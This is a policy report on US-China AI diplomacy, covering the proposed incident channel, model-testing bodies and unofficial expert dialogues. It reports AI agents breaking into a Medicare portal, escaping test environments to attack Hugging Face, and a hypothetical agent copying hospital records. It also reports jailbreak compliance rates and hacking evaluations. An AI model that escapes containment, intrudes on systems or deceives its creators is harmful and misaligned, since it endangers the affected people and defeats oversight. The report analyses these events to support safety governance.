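The United States and China promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times.

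There is no public sign of a separate session between officials. Xinhua reports Xi's appeal for closer communication on AI risks but doesn't mention a new round. According to AsiaOne, Bessent didn't mention one either in a television interview the day after the meeting. China's commerce ministry did announce that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Since the first AI session took place within the trade talks, a ministry that announced a video call about tariffs would probably have announced a second AI session too.

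Either the officials missed their date or the two governments counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. That would have been a poor substitute, because the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farm goods, fentanyl and Taiwan, which left little time to discuss how to test a model or when to send a warning.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC after the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the guardrails as an agreement, but this market-news site is a weak source, and the remarks it quotes support a weaker claim. Trump said the two leaders agreed that they had "a strong interest" in the subject, and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He then said they had not discussed the definition. On the same day, he said he opposed strong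 regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Xinhua doesn't mention guardrails.

No list of guardrails is public, and one may not exist. Trump could have meant the dialogue, the alert channel and the understanding about humans in military decisions. Even so, his tone had changed since September, when he named only the Justice Department as a guardrail.

### What is known about the channel

The two governments have published one sentence about the channel, agreeing to establish it. American officials have described its scope differently each time. The proposal in New York concerned AI incidents that threaten national security, the September fact sheet covers all "SI incidents", and Bessent spoke in November of "serious" ones. He has also mentioned possible protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for preventing non-state actors from gaining cyber and biological weapons capabilities, but The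 Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) describes these as topics for future discussion.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. The channel is also separate from the military crisis communications that the two governments agreed to speed up in September, so if a faulty drone crossed a border, officials would first have to decide which line to use.

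The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident shows what a more complete arrangement looks like. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. The United States and China both belong to it. The last column of the table is a suggestion for AI, since neither government has proposed such rules.

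| Question | Nuclear convention | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What must a government report? | An accident whose radiation may cross a border and endanger another country | An AI system that acts without permission on computers in the other country, or is likely to |
| Who sends and receives the warning? | Named contact points, available at all times | Offices open day and night that can reach AI companies and network operators |
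| How fast? | At once | Within hours, even if the cause is still unknown |
| What must the warning contain? | Time, place, type of accident, likely cause and expected spread | The model, the network addresses, what the system did and whether it is still running |
| What follows? | Prompt answers to requests for more information | Answers to questions, preserved records and help with shutting the system down |

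The convention covers accidents that governments can rarely conceal for long, because radiation drifts across borders and instruments abroad can measure it. An AI channel would lack this advantage. A computer intrusion can stay hidden for months, and even a victim who finds it may not be able to tell whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

### If the victim were a Chinese hospital

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, about three months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay occurred even though Australia is a close American ally and shares intelligence with Washington.

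Suppose that an American company's AI agent instead gets into a hospital in Nanjing and copies patients' records. If the hospital notices, the Chinese government may know within hours. Cyberspace Administration of China rules, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical systems one hour to report a major incident. Investigators would see unknown software on American servers copying Chinese citizens' medical records. They would probably suspect espionage first, since Chinese authorities accused the US National Security Agency in 2022 of breaking into a university and in 2025 of breaking into China's national time service.

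Meanwhile the company has to notice what its agent has done, which could take weeks if the agent was supposed to be working in a closed test. No channel between governments can shorten that delay. The company must then tell someone in Washington, but neither government has announced a requirement that companies report incidents for use in the channel. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, gave developers 15 days to report the most serious incidents to the state. It mainly covered deaths, injuries and catastrophic dangers, so quietly copying hospital records might not have qualified.

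Once the news reaches Washington, an official has to decide whether to report it through the channel. Under the standard in the American proposal in New York, the official could easily decide not to, because nobody died and no power station failed. But Beijing would regard an intrusion from American servers as a security matter from the first hour. A threshold based on damage would therefore exclude some of the cases where a warning is most useful. A better test would be whether the other government might mistake the incident for an attack if it discovered it on its own.

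Suppose Washington does send a warning that names the hospital, lists the network addresses, gives the times when the agent opened the files and confirms that the company has shut the agent down. The hospital can compare these details with its own records. If they match, Beijing knows that the warning describes the event correctly, but it still doesn't know whether the event was an accident, because a spy agency could supply the same details about its own operation.

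Timing would help settle that doubt. A warning that arrives before Beijing complains is fairly good evidence of an accident, because a spy has no reason to reveal an operation that nobody has detected. The same message sent after China's foreign ministry has publicly accused Washington would look like an excuse. If the Nanjing warning took as long as the Australian one, the accusation and any retaliation would probably come first.

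Both the company and the American government would have reasons to delay warning China. The company might face lawsuits and Chinese sanctions, and the government would give a rival proof that an American laboratory had lost control of its product. These reasons are strongest in the first few days, when a warning would do the most good. A rule barring both sides from using a prompt warning as grounds for punishment would weaken them, though Beijing might find it hard to promise leniency towards a foreign company that had taken its citizens' medical records.

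The case is harder if the roles are reversed and an unknown criminal has built the agent from a Chinese open-weight model. Beijing may know no more about the attack than the American hospital being attacked. The useful message would be a request from Washington for help finding and disconnecting the servers. So the channel needs to carry requests for help as well as warnings, and each side needs someone who can act on them.

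### Why earlier calls went unanswered

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the American government said was an error. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang didn't take the call for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in authority, and China held the crew of 24 for 11 days.

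The two defence ministries opened their own line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that a hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

The closest precedent for the AI channel is a cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015. Each government promised timely responses to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They also set up regular meetings of ministers to review how well this worked, and a hotline for cases that became disputes. The meetings lapsed during Trump's first term. The AI channel has the same weakness, because a hotline that is part of a dialogue can lose its purpose when the dialogue stops.

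Better equipment wouldn't have solved most of these problems. Chinese officials are reluctant to explain an incident before the leadership has decided on its position, which can take days. Beijing also suspends military contact in protest, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. And some Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. This last objection is weaker for AI, because a warning about a runaway agent would protect China's own computers.

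### What made other crisis lines work

The line between Washington and Moscow had a better record. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. The "red telephone," as it was popularly known, was a teleprinter. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and left no doubt about what the other had said. Operators staffed the line day and night and tested it every hour, often with passages from literature.

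In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to help and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. A warning about an AI incident would similarly explain an action that looks hostile before the other side has to guess the reason for it.

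Later arrangements relied even more on routine. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notices about missile tests and other scheduled events. Most of the messages are routine, so the staff already know the procedure when something unusual happens. An Indian and a Pakistani general use a similar line between their armies. When the two countries fought in May 2025, a call on that line led to the ceasefire.

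Even a timely warning fails if it doesn't reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an alert. An AI warning could likewise reach China's trade negotiators but not the people who defend its hospitals, because the US Treasury and China's trade team arranged the channel and neither runs its country's main cyber defences.

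Washington and Beijing could apply these lessons without sharing anything sensitive. They could exchange a written test message every day and report minor incidents every month, even if only in a few lines. Chinese officials might find it easier to acknowledge a message at once if the rules said that doing so admitted nothing. Pressure to use the line only for grave emergencies would leave the staff without practice when one came.

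### The sceptics and the reply

Some analysts doubt that rivals who see AI as a source of power will restrain themselves or be candid. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had said earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." These analysts expected modest steps at most.

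The history of the hotlines supports a narrower form of scepticism. Governments have failed to answer when they were angry or embarrassed, and an AI incident would probably make one side angry and the other embarrassed. A channel could also cause harm. A government that had deliberately hacked its rival could use it to blame a runaway AI agent. And once a channel exists, a government might misread its rival's silence. If Beijing found an American AI agent in a hospital's network and had received no warning, it might conclude that the intrusion was deliberate, because Washington would have called about an accident. But Washington might not have called because the company responsible for the agent had not yet noticed anything.

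CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) gives the more hopeful view. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its new working groups could stop disputes from getting worse. Warning the other side also requires less than the "aggressive action" that Kreps has in mind, and the side that gives the warning benefits if it avoids retaliation for an attack it didn't order.

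The danger of false excuses is manageable, because governments can already deny responsibility without a channel, and the victim can check the times and addresses in a formal warning. The risk that one government will misread the other's silence is more serious. The governments could reduce it by stating that a missing warning proves nothing, and by requiring companies to report incidents quickly, so that silence more often means that nothing has happened.

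On balance the channel is worth having, but the agreement to create it is weak evidence that it will work. The first useful evidence would be one side warning the other about a small, embarrassing problem that the other had not yet found. A few such warnings would build more trust than another summit statement.

### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne reports that its future and the planned tariff cuts would apparently be left for that meeting. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, so if those talks broke down, Beijing could stop the AI sessions too, as it has stopped military contacts in the past. If the truce continues, the same officials will have a reason to keep meeting.

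The two leaders can make progress on the channel without agreeing on what "minimum guardrails" means. They could name the office in each country that will receive warnings, set a date for the round that was due in November and have their staffs exchange a test message before the truce expires.

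## Testing frontier models: the agencies on each side and what they could share

If the United States and China exchange testing practices, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects, each government must first decide whom to send. In both countries, most people who know how to test frontier models work for bodies that can't give companies orders.

### The American testers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more experience with frontier models than any other US government body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it test their models, but it can only make recommendations and can't stop a release. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). In July, NIST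 also launched an AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Developers haven't seen the answers, so they can't train their models on them.

The Energy Department is responsible for nuclear risks. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes these as the only classified tests of frontier models the government had run regularly.

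Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added a process for testing models' hacking ability. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, decides this with the help of a classified test. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Officials could use that time to warn hospitals or banks about flaws the model has found. The order rules out using this process to create compulsory licences.

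*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration finished the details in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published them.

Critics doubt that the process is voluntary. The Commerce Department imposed its embargo on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the embargo was not based on a formal test or an agreed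 threshold. Federal law gives American developers few written duties, but the government's actions give them a strong reason to do what officials ask. Their main written duties come from California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

### The Chinese testers and their rules

Chinese developers have many more written duties. The most powerful regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls what appears online. To offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must assess the service's security and register it with the agency. The accompanying standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Most of the required checks concern content, such as political speech and discrimination.

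Newer Chinese rules come closer to addressing the dangers of frontier models. China has added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has no comprehensive AI law, though a foreign ministry official said in August that research on one was speeding up.

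The AI Safety Governance Framework is the nearest thing to an official Chinese list of frontier risks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the main additions as a finer classification of risks, and principles for grading them. The framework covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also describes how an AI system might suddenly become much more intelligent, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

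The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It matters mainly because TC260 also writes technical standards, which regulators can later require companies to meet. The Carnegie Endowment calls the framework's remedy for the misuse of open-source models unsatisfying, because it consists of little more than a recommendation that developers assess how flaws spread from one model to another. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that people involved in the work had said extreme risks were on the agenda, but that they had not yet decided what to think about them. In version 3.0, published in September 2026, TC260 warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

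The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. One of its research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models. The science ministry funds research and has sent a vice minister to international meetings on AI safety. Neither ministry specialises in frontier risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported institute, probably has the strongest technical team. It trains its own models, so its engineers know firsthand how such systems work, and it runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

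When foreign governments ask for China's equivalent of CAISI, they usually hear about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented around the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. CnAISDA is a network whose members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

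### Expertise without authority

In June 2026 the Asia Society argued that this scattering of responsibilities could hold back the dialogue even when both leaders want it to succeed. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". Neither government has one body that combines the five functions an effective negotiator would need to draw on.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other institutes |
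| Judging security threats | NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA | Ministries of state security and public security, Cyberspace Administration |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Industry ministry, economic planning agency |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Political approval | President, through Bessent and White House offices | Xi, through the senior officials who oversee the regulators |

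If Beijing asked whether a new American model could break into a Chinese power grid, CAISI might be able to find out but would have no authority to reply. The NSA might already know but would have good reasons not to say. The Treasury would have to deliver the answer without being able to judge whether it was correct. An American question about a DeepSeek model would face a similar problem, because China's foreign ministry can't give orders to the Cyberspace Administration or the security services.

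The Asia Society recommends contact at several levels, with technical bodies comparing how they test models and security and diplomatic officials supervising them. The two governments would begin with narrow confidence-building measures on dangers that both already recognise, mainly cyberattacks and biological misuse, and might later address loss of control and AI that improves itself. The Asia Society expects this to take at least one to two years. It also urges American officials to deal directly with CnAISDA's members, and hopes the talks will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of them and give those few more power. It would like the White House to have a coordinator whom companies and agencies trust.

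The diagnosis fits the 2024 Geneva talks, where diplomats and White House staff led and no technical body carried on the work afterwards. But it doesn't mean that either country needs a single AI agency. American delegations to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union drew on the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the White House settled their disagreements. Nobody does this for AI yet. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai also said that AI diplomacy lacks a figure like Henry Kissinger with standing on both sides. The Asia Society accepts that mistrust is the more fundamental obstacle, and a better organised government could still decide to share nothing.

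### What the tests have found

CAISI has tested several Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That November CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

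The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026 were more mixed. CAISI found that it resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that it would help with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did.

The most detailed public test is of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI examined together with Britain's AI Security Institute. In the first part, each model received a known software flaw and had to turn it into a working attack. The tasks came from Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the second part, the model had to move step by step through a simulated company network and steal data. The ExploitBench figures below come from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, an aggregator's summary of press coverage, and the network figures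 come from TechInformed.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that Kimi K3 is 60% as good as its American rivals. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it and gave it network access. CAISI also reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot has since curbed Kimi's use for cyber offence, according to an October headline in AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter.

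Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. In November 2025 CAICT published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes, according to AI Safety in China. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks. CAICT and CAISI both find that Chinese models help attackers too readily. They are probably right, because they agree even though CAICT's parent ministry wants Chinese AI companies to succeed and CAISI's parent department wants American companies to beat them.

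There is less agreement about loss of control. CAICT gave it medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely soon. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, Kimi K3 also got around the barriers of a British test environment, so the risk is no longer confined to American laboratories.

Concordia AI tracks the trend across countries with a monitoring platform that covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform combines the models' dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index for each of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against.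 A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests and teach the model to refuse them. An agent can get out of control without ever receiving a dangerous request, so the developer has to make it behave well in situations nobody foresaw.

Concordia's August update reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The update came a few weeks after Concordia launched a new version of the platform, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests. Even if an index triples, a disaster isn't necessarily three times as likely.

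### Whom the testers answer to

CAISI is part of a department that promotes American AI exports, and its reports can read like product comparisons. It marked DeepSeek down partly for cost and adoption, which matter to buyers but have little to do with safety. It also counted censorship as a risk, a judgment Beijing would dismiss as political.

Political pressure on CAISI has grown. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a time. The known exception was its evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released in July. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House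 office. If CAISI published nothing about an American model, Beijing could not tell whether the test had gone well or officials had suppressed the result.

The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret and use it. Outsiders can't check its decisions either, because its benchmark is classified.

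On the Chinese side, Shanghai AI Laboratory would be judging its competitors. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, although its harsh marks for three leading Chinese developers suggest that it doesn't simply protect them. Concordia AI is useful because it is outside government and applies the same tests to models from both countries. However, it wants extreme risks to get more attention, which gives it some reason to emphasise bad news.

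The best way to address doubts about a tester is to repeat the test. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 and check CAISI's results or China's own claims about it. Chinese researchers can't do the same with closed American models, so China has to take American claims about them largely on trust. Some of these researchers argue that serious assessment requires access to the systems, but the Asia Society notes that officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain American technology.

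### What a rival could safely learn

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) suggests judging each joint project by the risk that it could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to cause damage. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable areas for cooperation.

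A protocol describes how to run a test without revealing its contents. It might specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, whether its safeguards are on and who decides whether it has succeeded. These details can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt. An American tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. A Chinese tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success as a pass will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Each might think the other was lying. Agreeing on the number of attempts would remove the difference without revealing either side's tasks.

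Shared terms are similarly harmless. Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal, made in a session at the 2026 Shanghai conference, for a common vocabulary for incidents, a standard reporting form and agreed levels of urgency. The proposal is based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules and signals to keep their warships from colliding, although both expected to remain enemies. An agreed definition of an escaped agent would also help the incident channel's staff decide whether to send a warning.

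The contents of a test are much riskier to share. A detailed test of hacking ability might contain 40 real software flaws, a copy of each vulnerable program and an automatic grader that checks whether the model has broken in. A rival could use this package to train its own model to hack, by having it try each task thousands of times and reinforcing the attempts that succeeded. The rival would also learn which flaws the other government knew about. Even the score at which officials begin to worry can be sensitive, which is one reason the US government classifies its cyber benchmark.

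Biological tests have a similar weakness. A good test focuses on the points where an untrained person would fail, so anyone who reads the questions learns where help would be most valuable. The governments could keep the questions secret but tell each other that they test for this danger, how many specialists wrote the questions, and how the answers are marked.

How much a rival would gain from seeing a test also depends on what it already knows. China has built nuclear weapons for decades and would learn little from an American test for nuclear risks in AI models, so the main danger would be a leak to a third party. But the two countries already attack each other's networks, and a good test of hacking ability could be useful within weeks. The Asia Society therefore thinks that nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be easier for experts to start with than hacking, even though hacking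 is what alarmed Washington.

Sheehan argues in the ChinaTalk conversation that the United States benefits when China gets better at testing its own models, even if no Americans take part. Some Americans would rather share nothing. But Chinese developers release many of their best models worldwide, so a danger that a laboratory in Shanghai misses can affect a hospital in Ohio. Sheehan would help China test its models for China's own reasons and would not ask for joint tests.

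### Exchanges so far

American testers have worked mainly with allies. In November 2024 the United States formed an international network with safety institutes and similar bodies from nine other members, including Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its ability in different languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, even when friendly governments tested the same model on harmless subjects.

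China is not a member of the network. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at conferences both attended. In November 2025 an expert committee of China's World Internet Conference complained that only a small group of countries took part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and proposed a system centred on the UN. Singapore might connect the two sides, because it belongs to the network and, according to The Straits Times, was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc.

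Legal uncertainty could slow even willing officials. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. China introduced AI export controls of its own in the autumn, though AI Safety in China doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases.

A first exercise could avoid these problems by using a model that is already public. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each download GLM-5.2, run the same harmless office tasks under one written protocol, and exchange their scores. If the scores differed, the engineers could find out why before either government had to rely on the other's tests for anything dangerous.

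## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

American officials have kept their distance from Chinese AI safety researchers, but American academics, former officials and businesspeople have been meeting Chinese experts for years. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. Some organisers say their talks prepared the way for the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, though the public record supports a weaker claim.

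### How the talks work

Usually an institution in each country picks a team, and the two institutions agree on topics and a venue. The participants often know people in government but can't make offers on its behalf. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that this gives governments "total deniability". If a retired American general suggests keeping AI out of missile-warning systems and Beijing dislikes the idea, Washington loses nothing, because it never made the offer.

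Private foundations often fund these dialogues. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Forrest has said he wants to protect civilians in war. He also has a commercial interest in calm relations, because his company sells most of its iron ore to China.

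Participants normally promise not to report what others say. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept even their findings confidential for over a year. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) reports that the two institutions kept their governments informed by inviting official observers and sending summary reports to government departments.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue grew out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019, where Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the university's security centre. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the first rounds. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later took over the American team.

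The first three rounds dealt with AI weapons. The teams discussed which targets and training data should be off limits, and how to stop a conflict from escalating by accident. Fu and Allen (2020) report in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that both teams wanted such weapons to obey the laws of war and stay under human oversight. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons on a five-level scale, from semi-automated to fully automated.

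In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants in a US-China dialogue describe how they moved beyond prepared speeches. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explains that if one side thinks the other doesn't understand these failures, it expects the other to rush unsafe weapons into service and is tempted to do the same. The memos showed that both teams understood the dangers. The exchange may have changed the experts' minds, but nobody has shown that it slowed a weapons programme.

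The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, without saying whose system it was. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Each team wrote its own scenarios too, which revealed its greatest fears to the other team.

The dialogue's main product is a glossary. Xiao and Zhu say the teams reached consensus on 25 terms, but according to Brookings, the teams only compared each country's definitions and did not try to merge them. The comparison is useful because the two governments can use the same words for different things. For example, a joint ban on "autonomous weapons" might forbid far less than Americans expected if it followed China's narrow 2018 definition.

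The teams published the first terms in August 2024 and then moved on to terms about AI risk. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 such terms and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Later rounds have moved closer to the subjects of the official talks. The 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, included exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than 40 people attended the 14th, in Munich in February 2026. They discussed loss of control and biological risks, according to CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

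Tsinghua's researchers drew on these rounds for their June 2026 collection. In it, Sun Chenghao suggests dividing nuclear command into steps and looking for those where both countries would rule out AI, because a complete ban is unrealistic. Xiao Qian asks for better communication about major AI incidents. No American contributed to the collection, so it is evidence of what these Chinese scholars want, not of a joint position.

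### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. No AI system should:

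- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- deceive its creators about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines

Within about two years, some cases may have crossed the line on cyberattacks. The main ones are the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Whether either crossed it depends on how much harm counts as "serious", and no institution is responsible for deciding that.

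The scientists tried to fill this gap in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that developers prove to their national authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the authorities and could eventually restrict market access for those who broke the rules. The statement also calls for independent research on safety and verification.

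In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and focused on AI systems that deceive people. A fifth meeting followed in London, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a recent graduate's essay that was a runner-up in an annual contest.

After agreeing on the red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is weak evidence of influence, because officials can praise a proposal without intending to act on it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is somewhat better evidence, because its 2025 version warns of AI that copies itself and seeks power. But safety researchers had written about both dangers for years, so its drafters could have found them elsewhere.

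### The National Committee's dialogue

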